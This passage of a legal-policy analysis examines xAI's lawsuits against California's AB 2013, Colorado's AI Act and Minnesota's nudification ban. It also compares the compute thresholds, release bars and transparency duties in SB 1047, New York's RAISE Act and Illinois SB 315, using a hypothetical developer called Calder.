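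Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that none of this means AB 2013 is constitutional. It does mean that a developer seeking as-applied relief needs evidence about itself from the first day. Calder would be in a better position than xAI because it has test results for the exact model it wants to release.

### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The taking claim could be stronger against a more demanding law. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, traces the claim to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, which the agency then used to approve competitors' products. The Court held that the agency could not do this without compensation if the data was submitted while the statute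 promised secrecy.

Musser found only one case in which a court had struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit invalidated a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the property completely, which is automatically a taking. The other would have limited that automatic rule to land, and applied the three-part *Penn Central* (1978) test, which weighs the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

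AI companies have unusual reasons to bring such claims. Much of their advantage lies in data curation and know-how, which patents rarely cover. Copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack because they are produced by a mathematical process. Trade secrecy is often the only protection left, and it ends once the information is public.

A legislature can protect a disclosure law from legal challenge by letting companies withhold trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that California's frontier AI law allows developers to redact them from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision, an omission that xAI emphasized. Musser instead suggests letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, because the Supreme Court approved such a procedure in *Monsanto* and a court would then be unlikely to strike down the whole statute. Redaction is cheaper for the state, but it weakens the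 law because the company first decides what counts as secret.

Calder would have a weak takings claim against a ban on release. The ban would not make anything public, and Calder would keep its weights and secrets and could still use the model in-house, so the property would retain some value. That leaves the *Penn Central* test, under which Calder could argue that it spent its money before the ban existed, if that is true. Even if Calder won, it would normally receive compensation, not permission to release the model.

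### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. Bernal then paused his own proceedings, so the two sides have not yet developed the evidence that he thought might change the result. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief.

xAI told the appeals court that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported, and again asked for strict scrutiny. In its reply brief, Popular AI writes, it argued that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to decide which data to gather for themselves. That is a plausible worry, but it is still a statement about AI companies in general.

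California answered that telling consumers facts about a product they might use is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). It also argued that xAI had not identified any trade secret that the law would force it to publish. This argument is probably the state's best, because it needs no new doctrine and the judges could accept it without deciding any of the hard questions about compelled speech.

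The hard questions worry the state's supporters. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, which calls xAI "SpaceXAI" because it is now part of Musk's SpaceX, reports that California wants the court to apply rational-basis review. A ruling for the state under intermediate scrutiny would save AB 2013 but give companies firmer ground for suing over other AI disclosure laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, supports California. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports the state and asks for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products.

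xAI seems to have a wider target as well. In a brief supporting a different challenge before the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) argued that a Ninth Circuit decision about drug companies, apparently *Stolfi*, undermines rights that companies in other industries depend on. If the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as commercial speech, Bernal's reasoning would lose its foundation. Sokhansanj had predicted in January that xAI's speech arguments were aimed mostly at appeals courts, or at the Supreme Court.

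A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They also pressed the state, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked its lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. That is a fair question, because the law's list of topics is expressly not exhaustive. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

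The Ninth Circuit issued the climate ruling nine days before the hearing, and it only partly favored California. Israel and Nielsen (2026), in *How 9th Circ. Applied 1st Amendment To Climate Disclosures*, report that the court let the state require companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which come from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the requirements to report climate-related financial risks and Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, probably violate the First Amendment.

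AB 2013 looks more like the duties that survived, because it mostly requires a company to disclose facts about its own product. A law that requires a developer to publish its assessment of its models' catastrophic risks may be closer to the rule on climate risk. If so, California's frontier AI law could be vulnerable even if the state wins this appeal.

### Colorado's Act and the four claims against it

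Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, requires more than disclosure. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, those that are a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The developer of such a system must use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

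Developers must also tell their customers, the public and the state attorney general how they evaluate and reduce those risks. Businesses that use the systems must carry out annual impact assessments (National Law Review, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*).

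xAI sued on 9 April 2026, about twelve weeks before the Act was due to take effect, and made four claims:

- The Act compels speech. xAI said it would have to retrain or constrain Grok so that its answers fit Colorado's views on fairness, and publish statements about how it reduces bias. It cited *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings.
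- It burdens commerce between states, because it reaches systems that companies build and run entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no office.
- It is vague, since terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" are unclear and the attorney general would settle their meaning later.
- It denies equal protection, because of what its definition of discrimination leaves out.

xAI's speech claim is stronger in Colorado than in California. Having to change what a chatbot tells its users is a heavier burden than having to post a summary of its training data, and xAI can argue that it designs Grok's answers much as a platform designs a feed. But the Act covers a chatbot when it plays a substantial part in deciding who gets a loan or a job, not just because it expresses opinions. Colorado could reply that it is regulating lending and hiring, and that employers have never been able to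 escape discrimination law by relying on a consultant or a spreadsheet. It could also ask whether anybody in the state uses Grok for such decisions. If xAI cannot give an example, its as-applied claim has the same gap that Bernal found.

On 24 April the US Justice Department, which the Trump administration had directed to challenge state AI laws, filed its own complaint against the Act, and the court allowed it to join the case. The department used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the federal government intervene in equal-protection cases of general public importance. National Law Review reports that the department's complaint was confined to equal protection. The department's support gives a developer's case more weight and resources, but the department can steer the case towards its own priorities, and it has no particular interest in whether tuning a chatbot is speech.

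Polis expressed reservations about the Act when he signed it. xAI's complaint quotes him approvingly, along with similar concerns from five other leading Democrats, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general whom xAI was suing, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). All five had pressed the legislature to delay the Act, and in August 2025 it moved the start date from February to June 2026. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened published a proposed rewrite, but nobody had introduced it as a bill by mid-April.

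Anyone relying on the Act in this form should first check what the legislature did after April 2026 and the docket of *X.AI v. Weiser*. If the legislature replaced the Act, that probably made much of the suit moot, as the new encryption rules did for Karn, and a court would not have needed to decide any of the four claims.

### The exemption that became a target

The equal-protection claim arose from an exemption in the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excludes the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The legislature presumably wanted to reassure employers that outreach programmes were still legal.

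Suppose two firms use the same software to choose who sees a job advertisement. The first sets it to reach more women because few women apply, and the second sets it to reach more men because men click on the advertisement more often. Both skew the audience by sex, but the first can point to the exemption, while the second may have to answer to the attorney general. xAI argues that the statute itself therefore sorts people by protected characteristics, and that a state needs a very strong justification to do this. Cahill adds that, according to xAI, the legislature made no findings to support the Act.

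The Justice Department split the argument into two counts. The first challenged the core of the Act, arguing that a developer who can be liable because of statistics alone will adjust its model by race and sex until the numbers match, and that where places are limited, a gain for one group is a loss for another. The second argued that the exemption authorises intentional discrimination. That count is much easier to plead than anything xAI argued in California, because it depends on the wording of the statute and needs no evidence about Grok.

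Colorado has decent replies to both. The definition covers only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and the duty to take reasonable care falls short of requiring equal results. The exemption applies to expanding the pool, not to choosing from it, and showing an advertisement to more people does not by itself take a job from anyone. The department's point about limited places applies better to hiring and admissions than to advertising. Still, "redress historical discrimination" is a broad phrase, and the Supreme Court has become very suspicious of racial preferences with that aim.

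Winning on the exemption might not have helped xAI. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court considered a ban on most automated calls to mobile phones, from which Congress had exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption invalidated the ban because it favoured one kind of speech. The Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional but struck down only the exemption, so the consultants still could not make the calls.

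A judge could do the same in Colorado by deleting only the words about diversity, and xAI would face a slightly stricter law. To get rid of the whole Act, xAI needed the department's first count or one of its own other claims to succeed.

Calder's state would run a similar risk if it added exemptions to its ban on release. If it exempted models built by state universities, Calder would complain of unequal treatment, but a court would probably apply rational-basis review and accept almost any sensible reason. If it exempted models according to the opinions they express, the exemption would be at serious risk of being struck down, and the ban might be too. An exemption for any model that passes a stated safety test, the only one of the three Calder could use, would be the safest for the state because it is based on the danger the ban is supposed to prevent.

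## Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in images: a ban on one capability

A legislature can forbid companies to offer a specific dangerous capability, rather than using compute as a proxy for danger. Minnesota did this in May 2026 for software that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic nude. xAI, whose tool Grok Imagine edits images, sued in July. This seems to be the closest any American lawsuit has come to testing a limit on a model based on a single capability, but the courts have so far decided only whether the state may enforce the law while the case continues.

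### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as a process that turns an image of an identifiable person into a new image or video showing an intimate part the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code. That definition includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so a picture can break the law without showing anyone naked in the ordinary sense.

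Minnesota's ban prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and from nudifying an image on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. The law has no size threshold, no exception for consent, and no requirement that the company knew what its users were doing. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

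The only exemption is for services that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator applies substantial skill and judgement of their own in shaping the result. Someone who paints a nude body onto a photograph by hand is using exempt software, but someone who types a sentence into Grok is not, even if the two pictures are equally convincing. The distinction makes sense as a way to limit the number of these images, since few people will take the time to make them by hand. It will be awkward to apply to programs like Photoshop, which offer both manual tools and AI editing.

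The exemption also leaves developers of open-weight image models in an uncertain position. Installing such a model on a home computer takes some skill, but the law's test concerns skill in shaping the output, and after installation a user may only have to type a request. The developer could answer that it no longer controls a copy on someone else's machine. But the law applies to anyone who "owns or controls" the software, and it explicitly mentions downloads.

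### xAI's claims and the state's replies

xAI filed its complaint on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and relied on the First Amendment. It argued that the law singles out images by their content and so must survive strict scrutiny, and that it is overbroad. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) answers the company's objections one by one. xAI complained that the law:

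- covers pictures that contain no real nudity;
- has no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic work;
- forbids images that the person in them wanted;
- makes a company liable even if it prohibits the practice and enforces the prohibition.

Gizmodo reported that one of xAI's examples was an AI-generated picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state replied that the law does not cover satire, because no reasonable person would take it for fact. But the statute's test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe that the scene took place. The state also suggests in its brief that someone who wants to show a politician as a shirtless strongman could make the picture without automatic tools, which would be unnecessary if the law did not cover such pictures made with them.

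The suit was mainly a facial challenge, although xAI asked the judge to stop enforcement only against itself. That brought in the *Moody* comparison between a law's valid and invalid applications, which helped the state. xAI had conceded that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who have not consented. It had also reported suspending 50,000 accounts and sending 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026 alone. It gave no comparable figure for the lawful pictures the ban would prevent.

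An as-applied claim has a different difficulty here. Calder's ban applies to a model, so a court could ask whether that model is safe. Minnesota's ban applies to each use of a tool, and the state could point out that it can certainly punish some of Grok's output, such as sexual images of children. xAI could realistically win protection for, at most, a class of pictures, such as political satire, and the law would still apply to the tool's other output.

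Minnesota also argued that xAI is not speaking through Grok Imagine, because the tool's users make their own images with it. Like the government in the DVD and gun-file cases, the state said it was regulating what software does. xAI could still rely on its users' rights through the overbreadth doctrine, but the state objected that a company that bans and even sues users for nudifying people can hardly represent them. That objection is sound for users who want to make nude images of a classmate, but much weaker for those who want an image of a governor as a sumo wrestler, whose interests seem close to xAI's.

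The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August supporting xAI but did not ask for an injunction. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

### The September ruling

Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused xAI emergency relief in his *Order* (2026) of 31 July because the company had asked for it only three days before the law took effect. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction. Federal judges in the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, weigh four factors when deciding whether to grant one: the plaintiff's chance of winning, the threat of irreparable harm to the plaintiff, the balance between that harm and the harm to others, and the public interest.

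Frank decided the request on the last three factors. AI Challenge Watch's docket tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, records that he did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success. He therefore did not decide whether image generation is speech, which level of scrutiny applies, or whether a state can hold a developer liable no matter what precautions it takes.

His main reason was delay. The governor had signed the law on 7 May, and xAI waited nearly three months. In passages that Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes, Frank wrote that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". On the balance of harms, he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", citing the nearly unanimous vote and a harm from fake nudes that xAI did not dispute. (Of 198 legislators who voted, one opposed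 the law.)

The state had pointed him to the lawsuits against Minnesota's ban on prediction markets. The governor signed that ban 19 days after the nudification law, and both were due to start on the same day. The ban's opponents had all sued by 3 June, early enough for full briefing and argument before August. The Eighth Circuit had also counted delay against a challenger in February, when it refused to block a Minnesota law on political deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the legislator who challenged that law had waited 16 months. xAI's delay was far shorter, and a company might reasonably spend some weeks finding out whether it can comply.

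The state's argument that xAI's losses were financial and that damages could make up for them is less convincing, because states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court. A company that loses sales because of an unconstitutional law may never recover them. Calder could make that point about a ban on its own model. It should also sue within days of the governor's signature, since the Eighth Circuit does not presume irreparable harm just because a case involves speech.

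### A pause without reasons

xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit did suspend it, in an order of one sentence that gave no explanation, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, described the appeal as still under review on 4 November, and no later decision is known.

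Courts normally consider the chance of success before granting an injunction during an appeal, so the order suggests that the judges saw a serious argument. They may have had doubts about the whole law, about liability without fault, or only about Frank's treatment of the delay. The order is one sentence long, so it doesn't show which, and it gives other courts no reasoning to follow.

The pause may also protect less than it appears to. xAI asked for relief for itself, so after *CASA* a rival offering a similar tool would be unwise to rely on xAI's order. The attorney general is the only defendant, and an order against him would not ordinarily stop a woman whose picture Grok had altered from suing xAI under the same statute, although xAI could raise the First Amendment in its defence.

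### Do safeguards get a developer out?

A developer can avoid the law entirely, without anyone's permission, by removing a model's ability to undress people in images. The law does not cover Calder's language model, which cannot produce images, regardless of its compute, but it does cover a small image model that a student has trained to undress people. Removing the ability seems feasible for image editing. The state's brief cites a declaration from xAI's side that the company can turn off the relevant feature selectively, and Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had changed in the state before Frank ruled.

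Keeping the feature and adding filters is much riskier. xAI told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). As xAI reads the law, those protections are no defence if a user gets past them.

The text mostly supports that reading. A company could argue that it does not "allow" what it forbids and tries to block, and a Minnesota court might accept this to avoid striking down the law. But the second prohibition, on nudifying an image "on behalf of a user", does not use the word "allow", and when a chatbot edits a photograph on request, the company's own system does the nudifying.

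Suppose Calder launches an image editor, and in one year Minnesotans ask it 2,000 times to undress an identifiable person. A filter that stops 99.5 per cent of those requests lets 10 through, which exposes Calder to penalties of up to $5 million and to lawsuits from the people in the pictures. A judge could set a lower penalty because of the filter's test results, but they would not excuse Calder from liability.

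Liability for outcomes means the state does not have to judge whether a filter is good enough, and it gives the company, which knows most about its own system, a reason to keep improving it. But it also threatens lawful uses, because the only certain way to comply is to withdraw the feature. The Supreme Court objected to a similar effect in *Smith v. California* (1959), where a city had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. Under that rule, a seller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Minnesota can answer that its penalties are civil and that Grok makes the pictures itself. Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable.

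A standard based on precautions would make Calder's evidence central. Oregon and Virginia took something like this approach on 23 November, when they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under their consumer protection laws. They alleged that the company had released Grok quickly and without industry-standard safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *SpaceX Sued By States Over Grok's AI-Made Sexualized Pics*). A company can defend itself against that claim by showing that its safeguards met the standard. The drawbacks are that experts will argue about what the standard is, and that a victim gets nothing if the company was careful.

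Minnesota's defence of strict liability better supports a middle position. The state argued that xAI plainly knows how to identify and count illegal uses, yet has failed to stop them. That is a reason to punish a company that knows its filters are failing, but not a reason to treat a company the same way if its filter failed once and it fixed the problem the next day. A legislature could exempt developers who pass a stated test before launch and repair reported failures by a deadline, while preserving the victim's right to compensation.

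### From fake nudes to hacking

Suppose Calder's state replaced its compute ban with a law, modelled on Minnesota's, that banned offering any service that lets a user break into a computer system. Frank's remarks about delay would still apply, because they have nothing to do with images, but his weighing of the harms would be harder to apply.

Minnesota argued that the injury happens when the software makes the picture, before anyone shares it. By contrast, finding a flaw in a hospital's network injures nobody until someone exploits it, and the hospital's own staff may be the ones looking. Calder could therefore argue that many of the uses the law forbids are harmless or even helpful. It could have security firms testify about what they would lose, much as more than 80 security experts had asked Lutnick to restore Anthropic's models.

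Consent would also matter more in a hacking law than in Minnesota's. Minnesota could leave out an exception for consenting adults without restricting them much, since they can take a nude photograph without AI. A hacking law with no exception for consent would forbid companies to let an AI system test their own defences. If the law had one, Calder would have to know whether a user is authorised to attack a given network, which is difficult to check from a conversation. Under strict liability, Calder would be liable even when a user lied convincingly about being authorised.

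The skill exemption would work badly for similar reasons. If it were copied into the hacking law, it would allow the professional tools that experts already use but forbid the automated help that a small clinic without experts needs most. The exemption would also cover less as models improved, because users need less skill to use a better model. Calder could not simply remove the ability either, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June blocked dangerous programming requests, but it also increased the number of harmless ones that were blocked.

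Yet the hacking law might be easier to defend under the First Amendment, because a program that breaks into a server mostly performs a function, while even a vile picture may carry a message. Minnesota's brief relies on *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal ban on tools for bypassing copyright locks and compared the tools to lock picks. When the plaintiffs suggested that the ban would stop a teacher from extracting film clips for a lesson, the court replied that she could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button. A judge who took the same view of hacking tools would probably require much less justification from the state than xAI wants the Eighth Circuit to require from Minnesota. Calder would then have more sympathetic facts than xAI but a weaker constitutional claim, and would do better to ask the legislature to exempt authorised testing.

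## State frontier AI laws: compute thresholds without a ban on release

California's legislature has already considered the kind of exemption that Calder wants. In early 2024 it was debating SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excused developers from most of the bill's duties if their model lacked dangerous abilities. An Assembly committee removed the exemption that June, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same threshold. These laws do not now bar companies from releasing dangerous models, and they are not known to exempt companies whose models are safe.

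### How SB 1047 would have excused a safe model

The exemption began as a duty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, every developer had to decide before training a model above the threshold whether it could make a "positive safety determination". In April the Senate renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended that month, it worked like this:

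1. The developer asks whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has, or comes close to having, a hazardous capability. This meant an ability that makes certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a mass-casualty weapon or cyberattacks doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.
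2. Before training, the developer can claim the exemption if it expects the model to score below a comparison model on every relevant benchmark and to be no more capable in general. The comparison model must either fall below the threshold and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities, or already be exempt.
3. A developer that cannot make that claim may still train the model, but only with cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It then tests the finished model and can claim the exemption on the results.
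4. The developer sends its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. If it is claiming after training, it includes its test methods and results.
5. A developer that made an honest mistake before training can correct it by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it complies. The exemption fails if the developer ignored a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that a comparable developer or an expert body had already identified.

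No official had to approve the claim, so the scheme avoided the open-ended discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. But Calder would never get a ruling that its model was exempt, and the attorney general could later dispute the claim in court and seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour.

Calder's existing evidence might not have been enough, because the bill covered what experts could make the model do after further training, and Calder had tested only the release version. "Reasonably exclude the possibility" is also a hard standard to meet, since a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A later draft from the California Legislature changed the wording to "provide reasonable assurance", which is easier to meet but still requires the same kind of tests.

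### Why the exemption went and the release bar stayed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, gives two reasons for abolishing the exemption. One came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and had complained of a "catch-22" in which a developer had to test a model to know whether it was exempt but could not train it until it knew. This was a fair criticism of making any safety claim about a model that does not exist yet, but it was wrong about the April text, which allowed a developer to train without the exemption as long as it took the precautions in step 3.

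The committee also reasoned that because the bill assumed models above the threshold to be inherently risky, it made "little sense" to exempt some of them. That does not follow, because legislators use a threshold when they cannot measure risk directly in advance, and an exemption corrects cases where the threshold is wrong. The committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". A better defence of its decision is that basic risk assessments are a small burden compared with the harm from one mistaken exemption, and that a developer has to do most of that work anyway to find out whether its model is safe.

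Companies well behind the leaders probably lost the most. Under the April text, they could have claimed the exemption before training just by pointing to a stronger model that was already exempt. Under the later text, they would have had to write a full safety protocol, even if its main argument was that their model was too weak to be dangerous.

The committee also tightened the bill's limit on release. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might only require them to try their best, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. The late text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, bars a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there is "an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical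 harm. It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

That bar would affect Calder very differently from the invented ban in its home state. The bill used compute only to define which models it covered, and whether a developer could release a covered model depended on how dangerous that model was. Calder could have put its model on sale without asking anyone if it had written its protocol, carried out its assessment and, in later years, paid for an audit. The developer judged the risk first, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement afterwards.

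A facial challenge to such a bar would probably fail under *Salerno*. A vagueness claim would be slightly stronger, but courts have applied the idea of unreasonable risk in negligence cases for more than a century. A developer's best option would probably be an as-applied defence based mainly on its test results.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, warning that smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but imposes different requirements above it.

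### New York's release bar

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or the model's own autonomous conduct. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

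Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that they introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and that Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amendments removed the release bar and the annual audit, sharply reduced the penalties, and copied in much of SB 53.

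The bar may have been in effect for about a week. Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 as the date the original Act took effect, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gave an expected date of 1 January 2027. Nobody is known to have enforced or challenged the bar.

People who want strong AI laws disagree about whether dropping the release bar was a loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, praised the bar because it would give the public "recourse" against a company that fails to protect it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the release bar was a single sentence, and its meaning would have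 varied with each new model. That flexibility is useful if the technology changes quickly, but it could make it harder for companies to plan.

### What the three laws require now

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that its definition of who is covered is materially identical to those in the other two laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

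| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | A public report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 15 days | The same report; incidents within 72 hours | The same report; incidents within 72 hours |
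| Extra duties of large developers | A public safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a filing every two years and a fee | The same, plus a yearly filing, a fee and an outside audit |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What a developer can satisfy by meeting a designated federal standard | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, so far as the federal standard is met |
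| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither Latham nor Cooley lists an exemption for a model that tests as safe. New York exempts some academic research, and all three laws exclude certain harms, such as those from information already public in a similar form. These exceptions depend on who built the model or the kind of harm, so Calder's test results would not qualify it for any of them.

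Under Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state emergency management agency designates federal rules that match the Act on incident reporting, handling catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, but if it breaks them, it also violates the Illinois Act. No federal rule seems to qualify yet, since the review that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary. Latham thinks a later federal framework with audits and incident reporting might qualify.

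As introduced in February, another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. Protection would depend on the developer's precautions, not on how dangerous its model is. The bill is not known to have been enacted.

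### Limits that developers write for themselves

The New York and Illinois transparency laws bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer could challenge this requirement as a licence under *Lakewood* only if officials had real discretion to reject a complete filing.

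The other provision has more substance. The New York State Senate (2026) text requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the abilities that would make a model a catastrophic risk, and how the company reviews its precautions before it decides to deploy. California's law also requires compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). So if Calder grows past $500 million in revenue and promises in its framework not to release any model that helps a novice make a nerve agent, releasing one would break the law, even though Calder chose that limit itself.

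Calder could also change its framework. In New York, a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It can therefore exempt its own model by rewriting its commitment, if it explains the change publicly. That gives much less protection than a ban on release, although competitors, journalists and future plaintiffs would all read the explanation. Calder would also have to describe the model carefully, because New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

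### A threshold that misses in both directions

Suppose Calder's model, trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, scores low on every test of dangerous ability. Brindle Labs, also invented, trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and in testing the model breaks into hospital networks without human help. Both companies earn less than $500 million a year.

Calder is a frontier developer under all three laws, so it must publish a report and tell the states about serious incidents. Brindle is not a frontier developer and has neither duty, though Illinois "encourages" developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. If Brindle then spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply, even if the extra training only improved the model's poetry. The laws cover only models trained on broad data for general use.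 A model trained purely on genetic data would therefore stay outside them at any size, so Newsom's point about specialised models applies to the law he signed.

The gap has widened since these laws passed. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but it must publish a report only for each new frontier model, so a model below the threshold would need no report, however capable it was.

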